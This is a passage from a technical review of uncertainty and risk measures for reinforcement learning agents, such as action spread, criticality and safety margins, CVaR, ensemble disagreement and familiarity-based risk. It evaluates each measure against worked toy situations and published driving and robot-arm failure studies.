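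A state can also have no spread because it is too late to act. Spielberg and Azaria test their method on a game in which the agent fires one bullet past an obstacle at a moving target. A hit earns +1, while a miss or a collision with the obstacle earns −1. They set the criticality to 1 until the agent fires and to 0 afterwards, because the agent can no longer redirect the bullet. The criticality is therefore 0 even when the bullet is heading for the obstacle and the agent is certain to lose. This suits their purpose, which is to choose how many steps ahead the agent should look when it updates its action values, but an alarm based on criticality would fail to warn of the loss.

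### The cost of random actions

Action spread normally covers one decision and depends on the agent's own estimates. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a measure that could be checked against what actually happens. They define the true criticality of a moment t as the return that the agent would be expected to lose if its next n actions were random:

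criticality(t, n) = E[return under the agent's policy] − E[return with n random actions first]

The agent chooses each of the n random actions uniformly from those available, including the one its policy would have chosen. It then follows its policy again. Criticality is measured in units of reward, so in a game where each point gives a reward of 1, a criticality of 0.5 means an expected loss of half a point.

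*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), an earlier two-page account of the method, explains why it uses random actions instead of the ones the agent rates worst. The agent's ratings may be wrong, so an action it rates as terrible may be harmless, and the true criticality would then come out too low.

They also reject the variance, using an example with 21 actions. In one state, the policy's action returns 100 and the other 20 return −100. In a graded state, the actions return −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100. Departing from the policy costs 200 in the state with a single good action and 100 on average in the graded state. The variance ranks the two the other way round, at about 1,814 for the single good action and 3,667 for the graded state. (Under their own definition the loss of 200 would be about 190, because the random draw sometimes lands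 on the good action. The ranking stays the same.)

To estimate the true criticality, Grushin and colleagues save the state of the game at time t, let the agent play on normally and record its discounted reward over the next 459 steps. Then they reload the saved state, replace the next n actions with random ones and record the reward again. They repeat this at least ten times, until the average loss of reward is precise to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. Stopping at 459 steps leaves out only about 1% of the expected difference in reward.

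No agent can do this while it is operating, so they pair the true criticality with a proxy that takes almost no time to compute. For agents trained with APE-X, which learns action values, the proxy is the range of those values. For agents trained with A3C, which learns a policy that gives each action a probability, it is the difference between the highest and lowest log-probabilities. Both proxies come from earlier work on how an attacker can choose the best moments to disrupt a game-playing agent. Those are the moments when a wrong action would hurt the agent's performance most, so this work treats the spread as a measure of stakes.

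### From the proxy to a safety margin

Earlier tests of such proxies usually replaced or disrupted the agent's actions at the moments when the proxy was highest and checked how much reward the agent lost. These tests could reveal false alarms but not critical moments when the proxy was low. Grushin and colleagues tested moments with both high and low proxy values. They ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of game and algorithm and examined one moment per episode. Most moments in a game have a low proxy value, so they picked half the moments at random and the other half to cover the full range of values. At each moment, they estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

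The relationship between the proxy and true criticality was noisy. Even for an A3C agent that won almost every point at Pong, the proxy underestimated the importance of some situations. Grushin and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on criticality for each proxy value and each n, rather than predicting criticality itself. They smooth the data and find the 95th percentile, the level that true criticality stays below in 95% of cases. Joining these levels across the proxy values gives a curve for each n. Where a curve dips as the proxy rises, they raise it to its previous level, which makes the limit more cautious.

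The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this limit stays within the loss the user will accept. Suppose the curves, at the current proxy value, stand at 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two, 0.8 for four and 1.6 for eight. The safety margin is then 2 for a user who accepts a loss of 0.5, and 4 for one who accepts a loss of 1. Once the curves exist, the system only has to look up the margin in a table.

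To check the curves, Grushin and colleagues rebuilt them from 760 moments and tested them on 200 others, for each of the 24 combinations of the two games, two algorithms and six values of n. Across the combinations, the true criticality stayed within the limit in 93% to 100% of the test moments. With 200 moments, chance alone typically shifts this percentage by about 1.5 points, so 93% is not far from the target of 95%.

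The check has two limits. It averages over all proxy values, so the curve may be less reliable at any particular one. By a rough, deliberately cautious estimate in the paper's appendix, each point on a curve is based on the equivalent of only 35 to 51 moments, and the supposed 95th percentile could be as low as the 85th. The check also covers only the loss from random actions. An agent in operation follows its policy, so even a perfect result would not show that the safety margin predicts the agent's own failures.

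### Deaths in Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested this separately in Beamrider, an arcade game in which the player's ship shoots at enemy ships. Their agents played at an intermediate level. In 100 games for each algorithm, they recorded the proxy just before the agent's ship was destroyed. For A3C, 47% of these values were among the top 5% of all proxy values, compared with 22% for APE-X. If the proxy were unrelated to the ship's destruction, both figures would be about 5%.

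The abstract gives only the higher figure and concludes that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of an agent's errors. For APE-X, the same reasoning would give less than a quarter. Nobody actually supervised the agents, and to prevent an error, a human would have had to react within a single step of the game while a safe action still existed. The 5% figure also doesn't show how many of the flagged moments were false alarms.

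The safety margins show how early a warning would have come. The table gives the average margin over whole games and in the last steps before the ship was destroyed.

| Accepted loss | Algorithm | Whole game | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 3.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
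| 1.0 | A3C | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |

A3C's margin was already well below its usual level four steps before the end. APE-X's margin was still at about its usual level then, and fell only in the last two steps.

These results also show a problem with the definition of true criticality, which Grushin and colleagues acknowledge. True criticality is high only if random actions would do worse than the agent's policy. If the policy is leading the agent to its death, random actions may do no worse or even save it, so true criticality can be low when the agent most needs help.

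They reply that the proxy usually stays high in such cases. An agent chooses a fatal action because that action worked in similar situations. If the choice of action mattered a great deal in those situations, the values the agent assigns to its actions will differ widely in this one too, and the safety margin will be small.

In a variant of Edge, for example, the agent swaps the values of the two actions, expecting +10 from the fatal one and −100 from the safe one. It takes the fatal action and gets −100, while a random action would return −45 on average. The true criticality is therefore −100 − (−45) = −55, but the range of the agent's estimates is still 110. An alarm based on the range would correctly go off.

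But the alarm would go off because the proxy differs from the true criticality, which Grushin and colleagues calibrated it against. A proxy that matched the true criticality perfectly would give no warning here. They concede that the high proxy value could be considered a false positive, and they leave a better definition to future work.

The reply also covers only mistakes in which the agent knows that the choice matters but gets it wrong, as in the variant of Edge. In Disguised, the agent expects +10 from both actions, so the range is 0 and there is no alarm. Mistakes like this may explain some of the 53% of A3C deaths and 78% of APE-X deaths outside the top 5%, but the data do not show how many.

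### The six situations

The table gives the spread of the agent's own action values in each situation, along with the two opposite readings.

| Situation | Range | Standard deviation | Read as confidence | Read as stakes | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 110 | 55 | confident | high | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | unsure | none | 0.5 |
| New | 0 | 0 | unsure | none | 0 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | unsure | none | 1 |
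| Disguised | 0 | 0 | unsure | none | 1 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | unsure | none | 0 |

Only Edge has any spread across actions, and the greedy agent never falls there. It always falls in Trap, where the spread is 0. The true criticality for one random action is also 0 everywhere except Edge, where it is 55.

The spread measures stakes correctly in all six situations, because Edge is the only one in which the choice of action makes a difference. In Disguised, it is correct only by luck. The agent's values there are far too high, but by the same amount for both actions, so subtracting one from the other cancels the error.

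The confidence reading does much worse. It labels the agent unsure in Coin, Trap and Safe, where the agent knows the odds exactly. It correctly labels the agent unsure in New, but for the wrong reason. There, the agent doesn't know which of its two models is right, and both models value the two actions equally. A monitor would have to compare the models to detect that doubt. In Coin, the uncertainty is in how much a single action's return varies, which the difference between two actions' average returns doesn't measure.

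Constructed examples like these say nothing about how often spread and harm coincide in practice. The Beamrider results show that they sometimes do.

### When a wide spread goes with harm

The spread is related to harm through the agent's mistakes. For an ε-greedy agent, the expected loss from the random actions is:

ε × (highest action value − average action value)

In Edge, with ε = 0.1, this gives a loss of 0.1 × 55 = 5.5, and the chance of harm is 0.05. In Trap, the loss is 0 because a random action is no worse than the agent's usual one, but the chance of harm is 1. The spread can therefore indicate how much harm mistakes would add, but it leaves out harm that would happen anyway.

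Even harm from mistakes increases with the spread only if the agent makes mistakes about equally often in every state. An agent trained to value randomness makes fewer mistakes where the spread is wide. With α = 20, it picks the worse of two actions about 38% of the time when their values differ by 10, but only 0.4% of the time in Edge, where they differ by 110. Its average loss per visit is 3.8 with the small difference and 0.45 in Edge, so the state with the wider spread has the smaller expected loss, even though the agent's values are accurate.

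A missed opportunity also widens the spread just as damage does. In a state where one action returns +120 and the other +10, the range is 110, as in Edge, but neither action does any harm. In Pac-Man, a wide range may mean that a ghost is about to catch the player or that the player has a chance to eat one, which is worth 200 points. Torrey and Taylor also found that importance rises and falls in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car rocks back and forth to get up a slope and the worst outcome is a delay. A wide spread is a better sign of possible harm when accidents change the return far more than any other loss or gain does.

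Even then, a monitor needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to choose the wrong action. The teacher that corrects mistakes in Torrey and Taylor's experiments gets this information by comparing the student's intended action with its own choice. This requires a teacher that can already choose the right action, and such a teacher is seldom available for a task that no other system has mastered.

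## Spread across outcomes and across models

The action spread is 0 in both Coin and New, so it cannot distinguish random results from missing knowledge, but two other measures can. The outcome spread measures how much an action's returns vary because the world is random, as in Coin. The model spread measures how much predictions differ among models that all fit the data, as in New. Designers have used both as measures of risk.

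### The distribution of returns

Most agents learn only the expected return of an action. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how probable each possible return is. *Weight a moment* (Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov, 2026) describes two common ways to store this distribution. The agent can fix a list of possible returns in advance and learn a probability for each, or it can divide the probability into equal shares and learn a return, called a quantile, for each share. In Coin, an agent with ten quantiles would place five at −100 and five at +10.

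The usual summary of the distribution is its variance, or the square root of the variance, the standard deviation. If an action ends in a fall with probability p and in a safe finish otherwise, its standard deviation is:

110 × √(p(1 − p))

The standard deviation of the return is 33 when the probability of a fall, p, is 0.1. It rises to 55 when p is 0.5 and drops back to 33 when p is 0.9. In Trap, where the fall is certain, it is 0. Variation among good outcomes also raises the standard deviation. An action that returns +10 or +120 at even odds has a standard deviation of 55, the same as in Coin, although it never leads to a fall.

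Variance rises with danger as long as harm is rare and nothing else in the environment is random. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) tests agents in such a setting, a two-by-five grid beside a cliff. The agent loses a point per step and earns ten for reaching the goal. The shorter route runs along a ledge, where wind knocks the agent off the cliff with probability 0.05. This route has an expected return of 4.8, while the detour always returns 4. Agents that maximised expected return took the ledge, while agents that subtracted half the standard deviation from each action's value learned to take the detour.

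### The lower tail

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level is the average of the worst 10% of returns, so unusually good returns don't affect it. At the 100% level, it is the expected return. The table shows how three summaries change as falls become more likely.

| Chance of a fall | Expected return | Standard deviation | CVaR at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
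| 0.01 | 8.9 | 10.9 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 24.0 | −45 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 33.0 | −100 |
| 0.5 | −45 | 55.0 | −100 |
| 1 | −100 | 0 | −100 |

When the chance of a fall is 5%, half of the worst 10% of returns are falls and half are safe finishes, so the CVaR is −45. When the chance is 10%, the worst 10% are all falls and the CVaR is −100, where it stays even if the agent falls every time. Averaging over the worst 20% of returns instead would separate a 10% chance of a fall, at −45, from a 50% chance, at −100, but every chance of 20% or more would still give −100. Averaging over a larger share of returns raises that threshold further but makes the CVaR less sensitive to rare falls.

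Like an action value, CVaR combines probability with severity. An action that ends in a fall one time in twenty can have a CVaR of −45, but so can an action that never harms anyone and always returns −45 because it wastes time.

### Entropy and prediction errors

Two other metrics mix several kinds of uncertainty in one number. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, scores an action by a weighted sum of the entropy of its outcomes and its expected return, where a low expected return adds to the risk. With U(s, a) for this score and w for a weight between 0 and 1, the agent then explores according to:

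w(1 − U(s, a)) + (1 − w)Q(s, a)

The entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on their values. A flip between +10 and −100 has an entropy of one bit, and so does a flip between +10 and +11. Trap and Safe both have an entropy of 0, so only the return term separates them. The agent must also estimate the probabilities, so its ignorance affects the entropy it calculates. If it averages its two models in New, the entropy there is one bit, the same as in Coin. If it estimates probabilities by counting outcomes, it calculates an entropy of 0 after one visit to Coin, because it has seen only one result.

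Gehring and Precup proposed a different metric in 2013, based on the temporal-difference error δ. This is the gap between the return the agent predicted and the reward it received plus its next prediction. After every step, the agent updates a number C, which they call controllability:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(|δ| + C(s, a))

Here α′ sets the speed of learning. Over many visits, C approaches minus the average size of the error. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + wC(s, a), so it prefers actions whose results it can predict. In Coin, it expects −45 and gets +10 or −100, so the error is 55 at every visit. On the first visit to New, it also expects −45 and gets +10. The error is again 55, but it shrinks as the agent learns. A large error can therefore come from randomness, from inexperience or from a prediction for the next state that is still changing.

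In Trap, the agent predicts the fall correctly every time, so the error is 0 and the state counts as fully controllable. On the first visit, Disguised produces the largest error of the six, 110, but only after the agent has fallen. Both metrics have this limitation because the agent learns the risk of an action by trying it.

### How models come to disagree

The simplest way to measure model spread is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same dataset but start with different random weights. Often each network also gets its own random sample of that dataset. Where data are plentiful, training brings the networks' predictions close together. Elsewhere, the networks extrapolate differently, and the standard deviation of their predictions grows.

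Training an ensemble takes several times as much computation as training one network, so many designers use dropout instead. During training, they switch off a random part of a single network at each step, which makes the network less dependent on any one part. If they keep doing this after training and run the network several times on the same input, its predictions vary, and they treat the variation as model spread.

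A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over the values themselves. In Bayesian Q-learning, as Zaghw and colleagues summarise it, the agent assumes that each action's returns follow a bell curve with unknown centre and width. It updates its beliefs about both after every return, and its remaining uncertainty about the centre is the model spread. A bell curve cannot fit the two separate peaks of Coin, so Zaghw and colleagues have the agent keep a joint belief about the averages of the return, its square and its higher powers. The agent can then be uncertain about both the expected return and the outcome spread, and can explore to find actions with a good average and little variation.

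### Separating the two spreads

The law of total variance splits the variance of a return into an outcome part and a model part. With θ for a model and Z for the return:

Var(Z) = E_θ[Var(Z | θ)] + Var_θ(E[Z | θ])

The outcome part is the variance within each model, averaged over the models. The model part is the variance of the models' expected returns. The total variance is 3,025 in both Coin and New, but all of it is in the outcome part in Coin and in the model part in New. An agent that learns only one combined distribution computes the same variance in both cases and cannot distinguish them.

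Clements and colleagues estimate both parts using networks that learn quantiles. For the model part, they take the variance of each quantile across networks and average it over the quantiles. For the outcome part, they average each quantile across networks and take the variance of those averages. The two parts again add up to the total variance.

This split differs from the one above, though both are exact. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two models of an action, one in which it behaves as in Coin and one in which it is safe. The total variance is about 2,269. The formula above attributes about 1,513 of this to outcomes and 756 to models, while the definitions of Clements and colleagues reverse the two figures. The formula compares only the expected returns of the two models, while the quantile version compares their whole distributions, which differ by 110 in the lower half. Two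 systems with identical beliefs could therefore report model spreads of 27.5 and 38.9.

In practice, Clements and colleagues use only two networks. They estimate the model part as half the average squared difference between matching quantiles, and the outcome part as the covariance between the two sets of quantiles. In a region with little data, a single network's quantiles scatter partly by chance, which makes its outcome spread too large. This chance scatter differs between the two networks, so it cancels out on average in the covariance. On the cliff grid, an agent that used the variance of a single network's quantiles took longer to find the detour and fell more often during training than one that used the covariance.

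The same agent treats the two spreads in opposite ways. It subtracts a multiple of the outcome spread from an action's value, which makes it avoid variable results. To explore, it adds random noise to the value in proportion to the model spread, which makes it more likely to try actions it knows little about. A high model spread therefore leads this agent toward situations that a more cautious design would avoid.

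### Uncertainty about later states

Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their model spread covers only one step. Their two networks learn from the same targets, each made up of a reward and a prediction for the next state. The difference between the networks can reflect uncertainty about how to fit the targets, but not about whether the targets are right.

Suppose a long, familiar corridor leads to New. At the entrance, the agent can predict the result of its next step exactly, so the one-step model spread is 0. But the return from the entrance is +10 under one model and −100 under the other. The agent needs a measure that carries this disagreement back along the corridor, as action values do with rewards.

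An uncertainty Bellman equation does this. The version in Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, is:

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

U(s) is the variance of the state's value across models, and p̄ is the average of the models' transition probabilities. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a value by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. The term u(s) is the uncertainty that this state adds. It equals the variance of the next state's mean value when transitions follow p̄, minus the average over models of the variance of the next state's value within each model.

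In Coin, with the result entered as the value of the next state, both variances are 3,025, so u is 0. In New, the average model gives even odds of +10 and −100, so its variance is also 3,025. But each model on its own assigns probability 1 to a single result, so there is no variance to subtract and u is 3,025. This uncertainty propagates back through the corridor, giving the entrance a standard deviation of 55 with no discounting, or about 33 with γ = 0.95 and ten steps to go.

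Luis and colleagues prove that the solution to their equation equals the true variance across models, whereas earlier versions guaranteed only an upper bound. The proof assumes that learning about one state reveals nothing about any other, and that the agent never visits a state twice in an episode. They consider the second assumption harmless because including the time in the state rules out repeats. But under the first assumption, learning about a strip of floor at one time then reveals nothing about the same strip at another time.

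The independence assumption can make the result much too small. Suppose the vacuum cleaner must cross ten strips of floor with the same polish. If the polish is slippery, it loses 10 points on every strip; otherwise it loses none. If both cases are equally likely, the total loss is either 0 or 100 points, with a standard deviation of 50. An equation that treats the strips as independent gives about 16, because bad luck on some independent strips would usually be balanced by good luck on others.

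Ensembles can also carry disagreement back from later states to earlier ones if each network learns from its own earlier predictions. In *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025) model this process with an operator on probability distributions over complete tables of action values. The operator applies the usual learning update to each table and adds noise for what the agent does not know about the present step. They prove that repeating this leads to the same final distribution from any starting point, as long as the noise does not depend on the tables. For a single state that leads back to itself, noise with a standard deviation of 1 builds up to a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is about 3.2 with γ = 0.95. The proof doesn't establish that the final spread matches the agent's real errors, because that depends on whether the designer sets the noise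 correctly.

Luis and colleagues use their variance to make the agent explore by favouring uncertain values when it can practise, and avoid those values when it must learn from a fixed set of recordings. The designer chooses the setting that switches between the two. The variance does not indicate whether the unknown result is likely to be good or bad.

### Combining the spreads in one number

A cautious designer may want a single number that reflects both spreads. The simplest option is a weighted sum of the two variances. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) argues that variance is a poor measure of risk. For example, doubling every return quadruples the variance instead of doubling it. The paper proposes a composite risk, which applies a measure such as CVaR twice. With CVaR at the 10% level, this means averaging the worst 10% of returns under each model, then averaging the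 worst 10% of those results across models.

Eriksson and colleagues also define an additive version, which takes the CVaR within each model and then averages across models. In New, the two models have CVaRs of +10 and −100. The additive version gives −45, while the composite version gives −100 because the pessimistic model makes up the entire worst tenth. They prove that the composite version never rates a situation as less risky than the additive version does. In a test with mixtures of 100 bell curves, the additive version underestimated the risk in the combined data, and the composite version came closer. They also report fewer crashes with the composite version on a simulated highway with ten cars.

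Applying CVaR twice can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose one of ten equally plausible models predicts a 10% chance of a fall and the other nine predict none. The agent's overall probability of a fall is 0.01, and the CVaR of the combined distribution and the additive version are both −1. The composite risk is −100, the same as for a certain fall, because it takes the worst tenth of outcomes from the worst tenth of models. A designer may want an agent this cautious, but the composite risk does not indicate how often it will fall.

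### The six situations again

The table gives each measure for the action that the greedy agent takes, using the agent's own models.

| Situation | Outcome spread | Model spread | Composite risk (CVaR at 10%, twice) | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin | 55 | 0 | −100 | 0.5 |
| New | 0 | 55 | −100 | 0 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | −100 | 1 |
| Disguised | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
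| Safe | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The outcome spread correctly identifies Coin as the only situation with random results, and the model spread identifies New as the only one the agent is uncertain about. Neither measures harm, since both are 0 in Trap, where the agent always falls. The composite risk flags Trap, but it gives the same value to three situations whose chances of harm are 0, 0.5 and 1.

In Disguised, every model wrongly predicts a safe finish. The models can agree because they all learned from the same familiar states, and adding more networks to the ensemble would only repeat the same prediction.

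The models' predicted returns may also differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Two models that predict +10 and +120 differ by as much as the two in New, yet neither predicts a fall. A designer can avoid this by measuring the spread in estimates of the chance of harm, as evidential critics do. But most studies of real failures have used the spread in predicted returns or actions.

### Failures in simulated traffic

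Failures can be much more common where model spread is high. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where one network controlled up to 32 cars on each map. For part of the training, half the cars earned extra reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, so the others had to practise in difficult situations.

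To measure uncertainty, they ran the network five times with dropout. They added the standard deviation of its five value estimates to a measure of how much its five action choices differed. They then sorted about 113,000 episodes into ten equal groups by uncertainty. Each episode covered one car on one of 10,000 new maps, and counted as a failure if the car collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate rose with each group, from 1.01% in the least uncertain to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

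They also used 1,000 training maps to fit a curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of failure. On the new maps, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed failure rates, was 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. That is large relative to the failure rate. In the main test, 2.25% of cars collided, 1.13% left the road and 0.20% did not finish, so at most about 3.6% failed. A forecast that gave every car the same 3.6% chance of failure could have an even smaller error without distinguishing any car from another.

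The ranking of episodes by uncertainty is the stronger result. If the overall failure rate was about 3.6%, the most uncertain tenth of the episodes contained about 40% of all failures. An operator who watched only that tenth would have missed the other 60%, and 85% of the episodes watched would have ended well.

The comparison covers whole episodes, so it doesn't show how long before a collision the uncertainty rose. The new maps also came from the same collection as the training maps. Marvi and colleagues tested the policy's driving on two other collections but don't report how its failure rate varied with uncertainty there, so it is unclear whether the fitted curve would apply to those collections.

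### Robots that learned from demonstrations

Two recent studies tested model spread on robot arms in unfamiliar conditions. Both use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They have no action values, so the spread measures disagreement about the next action rather than the return.

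Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add small random changes to the weights of a trained network instead of training an ensemble. They compare the movements output by the original network and four altered copies. As a check, they also measure how much movements sampled at random from the original network vary, which reflects how widely it spreads probability across possible movements.

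Each measure was evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The simulated tests consisted of 6,000 runs in 12 groups, in which the objects, their positions or their surroundings differed from those in training.

| Test | Disagreement between altered copies | Variance of random movements | Entropy of random movements |
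|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 groups | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.843 |
| Spatial tasks, objects moved | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.837 |
| Object tasks, objects moved | 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.428 |
| Long tasks, objects moved | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.911 |
| Real robot, cup of a new colour | 0.862 | 0.803 | 0.716 |

Disagreement between the copies had the best average, but the entropy of a single network's movements did better in six of the 12 groups. In the group with the lowest result, 79% of the runs failed, and disagreement identified them only slightly better than chance.

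The result also depends on how strongly the weights change. In a trial with 30 runs on the real robot, the AUROC was 0.75 at the best strength and 0.40, worse than guessing, at three times that strength. Lee and Har needed ten failed runs to find the best strength. A team that cannot risk such failures would have to choose the strength another way.

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) investigated why disagreement predicts failure. They reproduced an earlier experiment in which two separately trained policies attempt ten household tasks. At the start, the training data contained demonstrations of only three of the tasks. The policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on those three and almost always failed on the other seven.

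Averaged over this stage and a later one with more demonstrations, the rank correlation between a task's disagreement and its failure rate was 0.75. A count of the demonstrations for each task did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.82. In this experiment, disagreement between policies mostly reflected which tasks the training data covered, which can be found with less computation by counting demonstrations.

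Within a single task, the number of demonstrations is the same for every run, so it cannot help predict which runs succeed. The AUROC of the disagreement within tasks was only 0.55 in the later stage, partly because 44% of the variation in success came from repeated runs with the same starting position, which no score computed at the start could predict. When Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the images, instructions or scene, the AUROC within tasks rose to 0.75.

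They also tested a measure that needs much less computation, which calculates how far an observation lies from the demonstrations in the policy's internal representation. It predicted failures about as well as the two policies' disagreement did, which supports the view that both measures reflect coverage. But how well it detected a change did not reliably indicate how much harm the change would do. Some changes that it detected almost perfectly reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others led to complete failure. Changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well reduced the success rate by about 40 points.

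### Why disagreement tracks failure, and when it stops

A lack of relevant data often causes both model spread and failure. Where data are scarce, networks that agree elsewhere extrapolate differently, and a policy trained on the same data is more likely to choose badly. The correlation between spread and failure therefore depends on how often the agent meets situations it has not learned to handle, and on how many of them are dangerous.

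Suppose an agent meets 100 situations. Its models disagree in 18 of them, six of which end in a fall. Of the other 82, 80 are like Safe and two are like Disguised and end in a fall. The agent therefore falls in 33% of the situations with high model spread and 2.4% of those with low spread, a ratio of about 14, close to the one in the driving study. After more training, the agent avoids the first six falls and its models agree everywhere. Falls drop from eight to two, but an alarm based on model spread would miss both because the spread is now 0 in every situation.

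Keller and colleagues found that uncertainty became a worse guide to where a stronger policy would help after additional demonstrations. They estimated how much success would improve if the stronger policy took over from the most uncertain starting positions, and scored this gain from 0 for a random choice of positions to 1 for the best possible choice in hindsight. Disagreement between the two policies scored between 0.63 and 0.65 at first, and 0.31 after ten rounds of additional demonstrations.

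The correlation should also be weak where the danger is well known. In Coin and Trap, plenty of data leads the models to predict the same bad result. The correlation should be weak, too, where the models share a mistake. Networks with the same training data, sensors and design can all learn the same misleading shortcut, and Keller and colleagues note that members of an ensemble often learn similar functions. A broken sensor that always reports a dry floor would cause the same error in all of them.

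If an operator takes over whenever model spread is high and prevents accidents, the accidents left on record are the ones that happened when spread was low. These records would show little connection between model spread and harm, even if the monitor worked well. To measure the connection fairly, the designers would need to find out what the agent would have done without the operator, for instance by replaying the same situations in a simulator.

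## Unfamiliar states and uncertainty about which state one is in

Model spread is an indirect sign that an agent lacks relevant experience. Comparing the current state with those the agent has already visited is a more direct measure of familiarity. An agent can also be unsure which state it is in, because its sensors show only part of the situation. Either problem can occur without the other, although people describe both as "not knowing the state". A robot vacuum cleaner in a new house may know its exact position from a laser scanner without ever having been anywhere similar. At home with a dirty camera, it may be unable to tell the top of the stairs from the front door, although it has visited both hundreds of times.

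### A memory of known states

García and Fernández turn familiarity into a risk number. Their agent keeps a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the return that follows. A state is a list of numbers, such as a position and an angle, and the distance between two states is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. The risk of a state s depends only on its distance to the nearest stored state:

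risk(s) = 0 if the nearest stored state is closer than θ, otherwise 1

The threshold θ is the average distance between successive states in a normal run, so a state counts as known if it lies within about one ordinary step of a stored one.

The memory comes from a baseline controller, which performs the task safely but not very well. At first the memory is empty, so the baseline makes every decision. Whenever the agent reaches an unknown state, it takes the baseline's action and stores the case. In known states it copies the action of the nearest case. Once the memory covers nearly everything the baseline does, the agent starts to explore by adding random noise to the stored actions. If the noise leads it into an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent is back in a known one. The agent adds new cases to the memory only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so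 far.

García and Fernández tested the method on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Numbers describing the state | Failure | Maximum number of cases | Failures while exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 3 | hitting a wall or obstacle | 207 | none in 500 trials with noise of 0.0009, 78.8 on average with 0.09 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | pole tilts over 12 degrees or cart leaves the track | 12,572 | 243 in the high-noise runs of 12,000 trials |
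| Hovering a helicopter | 12 | crash | 49,735 | none in 5,000 episodes with noise up to 0.0009, few with 0.009 |
| Running a company | 12 | bankruptcy | 513 | none in 100 episodes with noise up to 9, few with 90 |

The helicopter task provides some evidence that unfamiliar states are dangerous. An agent that stored every state from 100 baseline flights, about 600,000 cases, and always copied the action from the nearest one crashed continually. García and Fernández suggest that small copying errors add up until the helicopter is far from any stored case, where the copied action no longer fits. The agent that used the baseline in such states learned to hover without crashing.

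The method also doesn't need accidents to learn from. For comparison, García and Fernández trained agents to estimate Geibel and Wysotzki's probability of entering an error state. Learning this estimate took about 3,000 episodes in the helicopter task and involved crashes. In the company task, bankruptcies were too rare for the agents to learn it at all.

But these failure counts cover the whole system, including the baseline and the cautious updates, so they do not show how often a state with a risk of 1 led to harm. The counts are still evidence that many accidents can happen even when the risk is 0. In the parking task, increasing exploration noise a hundredfold raised the number of collisions from 0 to 78.8, while every known state kept its risk of 0. In another test, García and Fernández switched exploration off and tripled the random error in the steering. The car then collided repeatedly,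 although it had not collided with the same memory before.

### What connects familiarity with safety

A low distance to past experience implies safety only under further assumptions, one of which is that the baseline is safe and so everything in the initial memory is too. García and Fernández also started the helicopter task with memories from two poor policies, one that crashed occasionally and one that crashed in nearly every episode. Both memories led to more crashes during exploration. Such a memory can include the states just before a crash, and their measured risk is then 0.

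Trap is the extreme case, because the agent knows the state well and always falls there. A measure that only records visits gives it a risk of 0. García and Fernández's memory could do better if a safe baseline filled it. The baseline would never enter Trap, and the agent would not store episodes that end in a fall because they earn too little, so Trap would keep a risk of 1. Handing control to the baseline would still not help, because both actions in Trap are fatal. The same rule fails in Coin, where the first safe finish puts the state into the memory and later falls do not remove it. Coin's risk then becomes 0, although the agent still falls there half the time.

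García and Fernández also assume that every error state is unknown. Even if this is true, an agent can reach an error state in one step from a known state near the boundary of the known region. In the pole task, 126 of the 243 failures happened in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the failure rate more than halved. Over that time, the known states became concentrated around an upright pole and a centred cart, far from the states that count as failures. The chance of harm depended on the distance to the error states, but the risk function doesn't include that distance. García and Fernández acknowledge the problem and suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead directly to an error.

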